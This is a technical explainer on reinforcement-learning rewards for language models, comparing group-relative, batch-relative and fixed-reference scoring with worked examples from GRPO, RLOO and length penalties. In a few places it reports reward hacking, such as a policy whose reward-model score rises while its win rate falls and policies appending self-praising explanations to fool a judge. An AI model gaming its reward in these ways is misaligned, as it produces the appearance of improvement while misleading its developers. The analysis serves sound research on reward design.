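# How batch-relative and fixed-reference rewards misdirect reinforcement learning

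## Scoring a response by comparison

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. By then, the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

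The policy is the model being trained, and a response (also called a "rollout" or "completion") is one complete output that it samples for a prompt. In one training step, the responses to a single prompt form a group, and the responses to all prompts form the batch. A run repeats the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

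A short program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one. Most other tasks need a judge, meaning a reward model or a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Back to Basics*. If it gives two responses the scores r and r′, it implies that people prefer the first with probability σ(r − r′), where σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would not change it.

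Judges also measure progress, most often through a win rate, the share of comparisons that a response or model wins, with ties counted as half. The win rate can catch reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on the raw score of a reward model, and the score kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the model won 0.37 percent of its comparisons with the SFT model it had started from, and its answers were more than twice as long.

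### From rewards to an update

The rule behind nearly all of this training is the policy gradient. In symbols, the direction in which the weights move is

g = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y a response, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives that response to that prompt. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. A is the advantage, a number that scales the update in that direction and, when negative, reverses it so that y becomes less likely. E is the average over sampled prompts and responses.

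The simplest choice for A is the reward itself. This gives the correct gradient on average, but the estimate is noisy. If every reward lies between 7 and 9, every sampled response has its probability pushed up, even the poor ones, and the policy learns only from differences in the size of the pushes. So practitioners subtract a baseline, a number close to the reward they would expect for that prompt. This doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any baseline that does not depend on y.

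Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model or critic, which learns to predict the reward. That is expensive. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once under PPO: the policy, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and the critic. Two cheaper methods take the baseline from the other responses in the group. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the mean reward of the others, so that in a group of G responses

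Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a judge gives four responses to one prompt the rewards 8, 6, 5 and 1. The last three rewards average 4, so the first response's RLOO advantage is 8 − 4 = 4. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards, which is 5, and divides by their standard deviation. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 0 and 16, which average 6.5, so the standard deviation is 2.55 and the first response's GRPO advantage is (8 − 5) / 2.55 = 1.18.

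| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.33 | −1.57 |

(*DeepSeekMath* writes only "std". Software that divides by G − 1 inside the standard deviation gives GRPO advantages 13 percent smaller in this example.)

The two columns differ only in scale. As Lambert shows, the RLOO advantage is always G/(G − 1), here 4/3, times the reward's difference from the group mean, and GRPO divides that same difference by the group's standard deviation. Adding 10 to all four rewards changes neither column. Multiplying them by ten makes the RLOO advantages ten times larger but does not change GRPO's. So a group with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 gets the same GRPO advantages as a group with 1, 0, 0 and 0. In both groups, the first response gets 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every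 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops such prompts from the batch to save computation.

Both methods do well without a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues found that plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, depending on the model and dataset, and that RLOO also outperformed PPO. With 64 responses per question, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set.

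### A baseline is not a comparative reward

In the example above, grouping the response with different responses would have changed its advantage but not its reward of 8. The average reward over a run would therefore still show whether the judge liked the later responses better. A comparative reward, however, comes from comparing the response with another one, so a response has no reward on its own.

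Length penalties show the contrast. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts a penalty of α · L / L_max, where L is the response's length in tokens, L_max is the longest length allowed and α is a small weight. With α at 0.2 and a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response loses 0.05, whatever else the policy wrote in that step. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measure how many standard deviations a response's length is above or below its group's mean. They multiply that figure by −0.5, apply tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1) and multiply the result by 0.3. For a correct response, they add this to a base reward of 1. A correct 1,000-token response therefore receives a reward of 1.18 if the other responses in its group are 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long, but 0.82 if they are 250, 500 and 750.

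The same split exists for quality. A reward model's score minus the mean score of the group is a reward with a baseline. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparative reward, in which a judge compares the other responses in the group with one drawn at random. A response gets +1 if it beats the drawn one and −1 if it does not. These numbers serve directly as advantages, because the comparison takes the place of subtracting a baseline.

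Subtracting another response's score is not enough to make a reward comparative. The ReMax algorithm, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise in *REINFORCE++*, subtracts the score of the response that the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. For a given prompt, this score does not depend on the sampled response, so it is a baseline, and the policy is still trained to maximise the judge's original score. Fu and colleagues also start from a difference of scores, r − r_ref, where r_ref is the score of a reference response, but they then apply the sigmoid. After that step, no subtraction recovers the original reward, and the reward gained from one more point depends on r_ref.

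A batch-relative reward and a baseline are easy to confuse because both are often computed from the same group of responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes RLOO-LP, a method by Arora and Zanette that standardises each correct response's length against the other correct responses to the same prompt, turns the result into a discount on the reward, and then subtracts the leave-one-out baseline. Standardising the lengths determines what the training rewards, while subtracting the baseline only reduces noise.

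Hu and colleagues object that critic-free methods such as GRPO and RLOO reward a response for being better than its companions and not for being "globally good". For RLOO that seems wrong, because its baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, so the policy moves towards a higher expected reward. The objection is stronger against GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. In their own test, with only 30 training questions, GRPO reached 95 percent on those questions and 0 percent on the following year's competition, while normalising over the whole batch gave 71 and 2.5 percent. That is a reason to be careful with the divisor in small groups, but it does not mean that subtracting a group mean makes the reward comparative.

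### What to compare with

A batch-relative reward compares a response with other current samples, from the same group or the whole batch, as in *ERR+* and *Writing-Zero*. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) also does this for length, scoring each response by where it falls between the shortest and the longest in its group. A fixed-reference reward compares a response with a stored response or with the output of a model that does not change during training, as in the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) applies this to length, with a penalty that depends on the ratio between the response's length and that of a stored genuine response. The penalty is zero within a tolerance band and grows linearly beyond it, up to a cap.

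Practitioners compare responses in creative writing mainly because nobody has an absolute scale for scoring them. Jia and colleagues argue that judges assess such work more reliably in pairs, and that policies trained on single scores learn to exploit them, for instance by appending long explanations of how well the answer meets the request even when it doesn't. Comparing a response with the policy's current samples also requires neither a value model nor a collection of reference texts, since the policy has already generated the samples for the update. These samples improve as the policy does.

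The usual argument for comparing lengths within a group is that prompts differ in difficulty. Hard prompts call for longer answers, so Jiang and colleagues reason that an absolute penalty would punish hard prompts too much, and they use the group's mean length as a proxy for difficulty. This argument is weaker than it looks, because any method that subtracts the group's mean reward already cancels the part of an absolute penalty that all the responses share, leaving only the spread between them. If two responses to an easy prompt have 500 and 600 tokens and two to a hard one have 5,000 and 6,000, an absolute penalty is still ten times stronger on the hard prompt after the subtraction, while a penalty on standardised length is equally strong on both. Comparing lengths within a group does help, but the gain comes from dividing by the spread, which GRPO partly does anyway.

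A fixed reference has the advantage of staying the same throughout a run. A reward of 0.73 under the sigmoid scheme means the same judged preference over the same response at the start and at the end, so the reward curve shows progress against a known standard. The average of a group's standardised lengths cannot show progress, because it is zero at every step by construction. A fixed reference also takes little compute, because one stored score can serve for the whole run, and Fu and colleagues found that a single reference response per prompt was enough.

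### The scoring reference and the KL anchor

Papers use the word "reference" for a second thing. Many training runs include a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which it started. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues give, the reward becomes

R = r − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the frozen model is best called the KL anchor. The KL penalty is meant to limit how far the policy drifts from this anchor. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without the penalty, optimising against a reward model makes the policy's text less coherent.

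The anchor's penalty measures how much more probable the policy's response is under the policy than under the frozen model. It involves no second response and no judge, so a bad response that is equally likely under both models incurs no penalty. A scoring reference supplies a text, or the score of a text, to compare with the policy's response. Fu and colleagues use both in a single reward: the sigmoid of the score difference at the end of the response, and a KL penalty on every token.

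The same SFT model can serve as both the fixed reference for scoring and the anchor for the KL penalty, and a run can change one without changing the other. RLOO puts the KL term in the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, with a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. An iterative variant in the same paper resets the anchor to the current policy at the start of each round. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs drop the penalty entirely. A run may therefore score every response against a fixed reference even if its configuration file lists no reference model, and a listed model may serve only as an anchor.

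A reward that compares a response with other samples from the current policy doesn't measure what they all share, so the shortest of several very long answers gets the top length score. A reward that compares a response with a fixed reference stops distinguishing good responses from better ones once the policy beats the reference nearly every time.

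## Working out what a comparison rewards

It is usually possible to work out on paper, before a run starts, which policies a reward favours. Take one prompt and one response y to it. Average the advantage that y would get over all the other responses that the policy might have sampled alongside it, and call the result u(y). The expected update for that prompt is then

g = E[ u(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

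This is an ordinary policy gradient with u(y) in place of the reward. It pushes a response's probability up if its u(y) is above the policy's average, and down if it is below.

When u(y) depends only on the response, training increases the average reward, and the reward curve tracks its progress. Under a comparative reward, u(y) often depends on the policy as well, because the policy supplies the opponents. The policy with the highest average reward can then be quite different from the policy at which training stops. A stationary point is a policy at which the expected update is zero. It may be the best policy or a bad one whose samples provide no training signal. The test is to give some other response a small probability and check whether training increases that probability. If this would not happen for any other response, the policy is stable.

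### Subtracting the group mean

Start with the leave-one-out baseline, where bᵢ is the mean reward of the other responses in the group. It adds −bᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) to the update. The policy samples its responses independently, so bᵢ carries no information about yᵢ, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[ bᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) ] = E[ bᵢ ] · E[ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) ]

The second factor is zero, as before, because π · ∇ log π equals ∇π and the probabilities always sum to 1. So the baseline has no effect on the expected update. Han and Hu (2026) stress in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the argument needs only independence. The baseline may be random and may differ from one response to the next.

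The mean of the whole group depends on yᵢ because it includes rᵢ, but subtracting it only multiplies the RLOO advantage by (G − 1)/G. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) correctly calls the resulting estimate biased, because its expectation is that fraction of the true gradient. The factor is the same for every prompt and response (3/4 in a group of four, 7/8 in a group of eight), so it shortens the step without changing its direction. As Han and Hu point out, adjusting the learning rate compensates for this. The factor does matter slightly when the loss contains a separate KL penalty, as in GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that it multiplies the reward but not the penalty. In a group of four, this is equivalent to increasing the penalty's weight by a third.

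The derivation assumes that the policy being updated generated the responses. Often they come from slightly older weights, or from a separate inference program whose probabilities differ a little. Trainers correct for this by weighting each response, or each token, by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and they usually clip extreme ratios. After clipping, the weighted average of ∇ log π is no longer zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. Han and Hu show that when the trainer weights token by token and clips, subtracting the group mean generally biases the update.

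### Subtracting a fixed reference's score

Suppose a judge gives a stored response to the prompt a score of 7, and the reward is a response's score minus 7. Subtracting 7 shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, so neither RLOO's nor GRPO's advantages change. Unlike the result for baselines, this holds in every group and not just on average, so the run would produce the same model as one without the reference, and only the logged reward would differ.

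A fixed reference therefore affects training only if the comparison is nonlinear, when the group mean is subtracted from each reward. The table shows the advantages, after this subtraction, of four responses with scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1 under five rewards. For the last column, a response's reward is the share of three stored responses, with scores of 2, 4 and 7, that it beats.

| Score | Raw score | Score minus 7 | Win or loss against 7 | Sigmoid of (score − 7) | Share of stored responses beaten |
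|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

A win-or-loss reward gives a near miss and a terrible answer the same score. The sigmoid preserves the order of the responses but gives most weight to differences near the reference's score of 7. Scores of 8 and 6 differ by 0.46 in reward, while scores of 5 and 1 differ by only 0.12. If all four responses scored far above 7, their rewards would be almost equal. In every column, u(y) depends only on the response, so the average reward is a well-defined objective and a rising curve indicates improvement on it.

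The same rule applies to comparisons with other samples. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the leave-one-out gradient as a sum over pairs, using the fact that rᵢ − bᵢ is the average of rᵢ − rₖ over the other members of the group. A reward that averages the differences between a response's score and the scores of the others in its group is therefore equivalent to RLOO, and it favours the policy with the highest average score.

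### A policy's win rate against itself

Now suppose the reward is a response's win rate against other samples from the same policy. A tie counts as half a win for each response, so the probability that y beats y′ and the probability that y′ beats y add up to 1. Let W be the average probability that one sample beats another. Both samples come from the same policy, so swapping them doesn't change W. Therefore W = 1 − W, and W = 1/2.

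If the judge compares every pair in a group, the average win rate is always exactly one half. A group of four has six pairs, so there are six wins. Each response takes part in three comparisons, which makes 12 results in total, and the average win rate is 6/12. This is true however good or bad the judge is. The curve of average reward is therefore flat whether the policy is improving fast, has stopped learning or is collapsing into nonsense. *Writing-Zero* instead compares each response with one randomly drawn member of its group and gives it +1 or −1. The average then varies from step to step, but apart from ties it stays centred on zero.

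Training can still proceed. A response that beats most of what the policy currently writes has a win rate above 1/2, so the update makes that response more likely. As the policy improves, the responses it is compared against improve too, so the average win rate does not change.

### Two lengths

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in either 100 or 1,000 tokens. Each response in a group of four earns a reward equal to the fraction of the other three that are longer, with ties counted as half.

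| Short responses in the group | Reward of each short one | Reward of each long one | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The reported reward is 0.50 for a policy that always writes 1,000 tokens, for one that always writes 100, and for every policy in between, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

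If p is the probability of a short answer, a short answer's expected reward is 1 − p/2 and a long one's is (1 − p)/2. The difference is 1/2 for every p. For a policy with one adjustable number θ and p = σ(θ), the expected update to θ is p(1 − p)/2, which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The all-long and all-short policies are therefore both stationary, but only the all-short one is stable. If a policy gives a mix of short and long answers, training on average increases the probability of short ones.

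It may move very slowly. When p is 0.001, no short answer appears in 99.6 percent of groups of four, and every advantage in those groups is zero.

An absolute length penalty has the same problem, so the comparison is not the cause. A penalty of 0.2 · L/4,000 subtracts 0.05 from a long answer's reward and 0.005 from a short one's. If all four answers are long, subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty they share, and the advantages are again zero. With a leave-one-out baseline, the expected update is 0.045 · p(1 − p), which has the same two stationary points. If length is the whole reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the two schemes identical. In a group with one short answer, both give that answer an advantage of 1.73 and each long one −0.58.

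The reward curve shows whether a run has reached the all-long or the all-short policy only under the absolute penalty, where the average reward is −0.05 for the first and −0.005 for the second. The schemes also differ in how they trade length against other terms. Suppose the reward adds 1 for a correct answer and gives the batch-relative term a weight of 0.2. The shorter of two answers then gains 0.1, which offsets a loss of up to ten percentage points of accuracy, whether the answer is shorter by 900 tokens or by 10. Under the absolute penalty, saving 900 tokens offsets a loss of 4.5 percentage points, and saving 10 tokens offsets 0.05.

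### Winning more often and earning less

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) analyses training on comparisons alone, mostly in simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. Its central result is that the expected update is the ordinary policy gradient with the reward replaced by its win rate against the current policy. In tasks with many steps, Yu compares what each run earns from a given step onwards with what other runs earn from the same step, so the formula gains a factor for the chance that the other run is still going. When Yu checked the formula against 400,000 sampled groups in each of five small random problems, it agreed to within about two standard errors, but without the factor it was off by 14 to 124 standard errors.

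If each response has a fixed score, comparisons and scores favour the same policy. The best response wins at least half the time against any opponent, so a policy that always gives it is stable. Yu proves this for deterministic environments in general. The result does not establish convergence, since the probability of the best response does not have to rise at every step. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of rewards and policies, it failed to rise in 3.2 percent. This can happen when the best response is very rare, and it can happen with ordinary policy gradients too. For example, if a policy picks the best of three responses 1 percent of the time, the second-best 80 percent and the worst 19 percent, the second-best gains so much from beating the worst that the probability of the best falls for a while.

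Random rewards are a more serious matter. Let option A always pay 1, and let option B pay 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. B's average payoff is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, far below A's. But B beats A nine times out of ten. Against a policy that picks B with probability q, the win rates are

- for B: 0.9 − 0.4q
- for A: 0.5 − 0.4q

B's win rate is 0.4 higher than A's at every q, so training on wins moves any policy that sometimes produces B toward always producing it. The average payoff drops from 1 to −0.01, while the reported win rate stays at one half. A fixed reference would not help if the comparison is still scored as a win or loss. Against a stored response worth 1, A ties and scores 0.5, while B scores 0.9 on average.

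Yu ran a version of this with five options and groups of eight. One option won 90 percent of its comparisons but did not have the highest mean reward. Training on comparisons ended on the option with the highest mean in 0 of 20 runs, while training on the plain reward with only a baseline did so in all 20. Training on comparisons was more reliable when Yu multiplied all rewards by 1,000. It still found the best option in all 20 runs, while training on the plain reward found it in 14.

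For language models, the randomness can come from the policy instead of the judge. Even when every finished answer has a fixed score, the approach chosen in the first sentence has a random payoff because the policy samples the rest. An approach that usually gives a slightly better answer and sometimes a disastrous one is an example of option B. If the policy can learn to write only the good continuations, the problem goes away, since those are separate responses with high scores. In deterministic problems with random policies, Yu found that comparisons ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (2.1 percent) in the opposite order to their true values.

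### Cyclic preferences

A judge's preferences may also be circular. Suppose it prefers concise answers to detailed ones, detailed ones to illustrated ones, and illustrated ones to concise ones. No single style is stable, because each loses to another. With 60 percent concise answers and 20 percent of each other kind, the win rates are 0.5 for concise, 0.3 for detailed and 0.7 for illustrated. Illustrated answers spread until detailed ones start to win more often, and the spread of detailed answers then favors concise ones.

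An equal mix of all three is stationary, since every style then wins half its comparisons. This mix is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nothing beats it more than half the time, and such a mix exists for any finite set of pairwise preferences. But with very small steps, a policy that starts near the equal mix circles around it without getting closer, and with larger steps it drifts outwards. The win rate is 0.5 throughout, so its curve doesn't show that the style keeps changing.

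A KL penalty can help here. Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Munos and colleagues, adds one to the contest. The penalised contest has exactly one equilibrium, and their algorithm converges to it. Vojnovic and Yun note that with groups of two, GRPO has the same reward term as this method. But GRPO uses a different penalty and a different update, so the guarantee does not carry over.

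A fixed reference rules out cycles because each response has a single win rate that does not depend on the policy. But the winner depends on the reference. Training favours concise answers if the stored answer is detailed, and detailed answers if it is illustrated.

### Group mean or whole-batch mean

REINFORCE++, the method of Hu and colleagues, subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of 1,024 responses, the mean hardly depends on any one of them, so by the argument for baselines, subtracting it leaves the expected update almost unchanged. The updates are noisier, though, when prompts differ in difficulty. If an easy prompt gets scores of 8 and 9 and a hard one gets 1 and 2, the batch mean is 5 and the advantages before scaling are 3, 4, −4 and −3. The update then pushes up the probability of the worse answer to the easy prompt and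 pushes down that of the better answer to the hard prompt. These pushes cancel over many samples, but group means would have given advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 on each prompt straight away.

Unlike a group mean, a batch mean does not remove what the responses to one prompt have in common. Suppose the policy answers one prompt in 1,000 tokens every time and another in 100, under the absolute penalty above. Subtracting each prompt's group mean leaves every response with zero. Subtracting the batch mean of −0.0275 gives the long answers −0.0225 and the short ones +0.0225. This may not shorten the long answers, because lowering the probability of every sampled answer to a prompt moves probability to answers the policy did not sample, and those need not be shorter.

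Subtracting the batch mean instead of the group mean also doesn't fix a reward that already compares responses within their group. Win rates average 1/2 in every group and standardised lengths average zero, so the batch mean equals each group mean. With a fixed reference, the choice of mean matters slightly more. The reference's score differs from prompt to prompt, so it no longer cancels exactly when the batch mean is subtracted. It acts as a baseline for each prompt and reduces noise.

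Hu and colleagues' results do not establish which mean is better. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6 with four responses per prompt. For harder tasks, they recommend a second variant that subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch. On mathematics problems that the model solves with Python tools, this variant averaged 24.1 percent, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. The variant and GRPO also use different forms of the KL penalty, so the normalisation may not account for all of the gain. The variant is attractive in theory because dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number changes the step size but not the relative weight of the prompts, so training still aims to maximise the average reward.

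### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's divisor differs from group to group, which changes the training objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, say dividing by it is the only step in the advantage calculation that does this.

The clearest case is a group of two. Scores of 8 and 6 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same for scores of 8 and 7.99. As Vojnovic and Yun show, GRPO with groups of two therefore trains only on which response scored higher, even if the judge gives numerical scores. In very large groups, the divisor approaches the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on that prompt, and the update again follows the gradient of the mean reward, scaled differently for each prompt.

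Common group sizes lie in between, and there GRPO still favors B, the worse option in the A and B example. Take a policy that mostly picks A, and a group of four with one B in it. Nine times in ten the rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, and B's advantage is 1.73. One time in ten they are −10, 1, 1 and 1, and B's advantage is −1.73. No advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, where G is the group size, and B reaches that limit in both cases, so losing by 11 counts as much as winning by 0.1. On average B gets +1.39. Without dividing by the standard deviation, B would get 0.075 and −8.25, which average −0.76. GRPO also keeps favoring B once the policy picks B almost every time. In Yu's experiment with the skewed option, GRPO found the option with the highest mean in 0 of 20 runs, as did the comparisons.

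*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a related failure when outcomes are random. Models trained with GRPO to predict probabilities became extremely overconfident, while models trained with PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation were well calibrated.

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that GRPO's advantage is biased, but they compare it with the unscaled difference between a reward and its true mean. By that standard, dividing by any constant other than 1 is a bias, and their own batch-wide divisor approaches such a constant as the batch grows. The important point in the proof is that the group's standard deviation depends on the reward it divides. An extreme reward increases its own divisor, which is why B's disasters count for so little.

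Right-or-wrong rewards cause much less trouble. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that plain policy-gradient training then maximises the average of p, the probability of a correct answer, over all prompts. GRPO, for large groups, maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p). Both rise with p, so a policy that always answers correctly is best under either. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies each prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). One more percentage point of accuracy therefore counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 5 percent of the time as on one that it solves half the time. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to plain p, and they compare the dispute to the one between two standard loss functions in classification. The choice matters when the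 model can't get everything right and gains on some prompts come at the expense of others. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

Adding a small length term to the reward can bring the problem back. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of their lengths, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that the division then turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

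With a KL penalty in the loss, the division also affects how far the policy moves from the anchor. In ordinary training with a penalty of weight β, the final odds between two answers are the anchor's odds times exp(score gap / β). If β is 0.04, the gap is 0.01 and the odds start equal, the better answer ends up at 56 percent. Under GRPO, the size of the gap has no effect. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that the better of two answers with fixed scores ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β in groups of two, and at least 1/(1 + β²) in very large groups. With β at 0.04, these bounds are 96 and 99.8 percent. Their result assumes that the anchor gives the better answer some probability, that there is no clipping, and that the policy can choose any probabilities for each prompt. The KL penalty therefore does little under GRPO to stop trivial score differences from moving the policy.

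### A bias against hard prompts?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that even without the division, group advantages are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. They measure the error against r − p, where r is the answer's reward, either 0 or 1, and p is the policy's true probability of success on the prompt. They count only mixed groups, which have at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Over all groups the average error is zero, as they also state.

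The error comes from groups in which every answer is wrong, because every advantage in them is zero. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, this happens in 43 percent of groups. Leaving those groups out raises the average success rate in the rest to 0.176, so the group mean is too high a baseline by 0.076.

| Response | r − p | Mean advantage in mixed groups | Mean advantage in all groups |
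|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Incorrect | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

In both rows, the last column is r − p times the (G − 1)/G factor from before, here 7/8, up to rounding. The factor is the same for easy prompts. Groups where every advantage is zero exactly offset the excess in the other groups, so the expected update still points towards the highest average reward.

Dropping all-wrong and all-right groups does not change this if the trainer replaces them with groups from other prompts, because a prompt that often produces such groups then appears in the batch less often. If the trainer instead resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group, the prompt in the example would count 1.76 times as much as before, which would favour hard prompts.

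Yang and colleagues' remedy keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. When the group's success rate on a prompt is below this estimate, the method strengthens the advantages of correct answers and weakens those of incorrect ones. On easier prompts it does the reverse. This raised GRPO's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6 to 52.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the MATH500 benchmark, the smaller model gained 3.4 percent on hard problems and roughly zero on the others. The gains are a reason to try giving rare successes more weight, but they are not evidence that using the group mean had been moving training towards the wrong policy.

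## Measuring length against the other samples

Kimi Team and colleagues introduced their length reward because their model's responses kept growing during reinforcement learning. Their formula places a response of length L between the shortest and the longest response to the same prompt:

λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

Each response is assigned a value λ, which decreases linearly with length from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives λ. An incorrect one receives λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If all the responses are equally long, they all receive 0.

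Arora and Zanette's method and ERR+ both standardise a response's length L as z = (L − mean) / (standard deviation). Arora and Zanette calculate the mean and standard deviation over the correct responses only, and subtract α · σ(z) from the reward of each correct response, where σ is the sigmoid function. In ERR+, Jiang and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation over the whole group and use tanh(−0.5z).

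### The same score at any length

The table gives both scores for groups of four correct responses. The ERR+ scores are those before multiplication by its weight of 0.3.

| Lengths in tokens | Kimi score | ERR+ score |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 9,500 / 10,000 / 11,000 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0 / −0.50 | 0.53 / 0.25 / −0.08 / −0.64 |
| 90 / 95 / 100 / 110 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0 / −0.50 | 0.53 / 0.25 / −0.08 / −0.64 |
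| 10,000 / 10,001 / 10,002 / 10,004 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0 / −0.50 | 0.53 / 0.25 / −0.08 / −0.64 |
| 9,000 / 9,500 / 10,000 / 30,000 | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.45 / −0.50 | 0.31 / 0.28 / 0.25 / −0.70 |

The first two rows match because multiplying every length by the same number changes neither score. Adding the same number of tokens to every response doesn't change them either. So a 9,000-token response can earn the top score and a 110-token response the bottom one. A policy also earns the same scores after all its responses become a hundred times longer.

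In the last row, one very long response sets the scale for scoring the others. The 10,000-token response scored 0 in the first row and now scores 0.45, almost as much as the shortest. The difference in score between the 9,000-token and 10,000-token responses has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05, so training does little to favor the shorter one.

Runaway responses are common in mathematics, where a model may repeat itself until it hits the token limit. Most of these responses are wrong. The Kimi formula and ERR+ both set the scale using wrong responses as well as correct ones, so one very long wrong answer can lift every correct answer in its group to nearly the same good score. Arora and Zanette's version avoids this by leaving wrong answers out of the scale.

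Jiang and colleagues chose tanh to deal with outliers, arguing that under a linear scheme, a response at the token limit would wipe out the differences between all the others. But tanh is applied after dividing by the standard deviation, which the outlier has already inflated. In the last row, the ERR+ scores of the three ordinary responses span 0.05, about the same as under the Kimi formula. Tanh limits the penalty on the outlier itself, but leaving truncated responses out of the mean and standard deviation would better preserve the differences between the other responses.

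### Nearly equal lengths

In the third row, the longest response is only four tokens longer than the shortest. Wording one phrase differently could account for that, yet the scores span the full range. ERR+ adds 0.00001 to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but this is too small to noticeably change the scores here.

One remedy, used by Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, is to take the difference between a response's length and the mean length of the correct responses, divide it by a constant, and clip the result. If the constant is 10,000, a difference of four tokens becomes 0.0004. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, instead divide each length by the group's mean length, so nearly equal lengths get nearly equal scores. However, a group with lengths of 9,000 and 11,000 tokens still gets the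 same scores as a group with lengths of 90 and 110.

If every response in a group hits the token limit, neither the relative score nor an absolute penalty gives any signal, even though these responses most need shortening. If three responses hit a limit of 16,384 tokens and the fourth stops at 16,000, the Kimi formula gives the fourth 0.5 and the others −0.5. That is a very large reward for a saving of 2 percent, but it does favor the shorter response.

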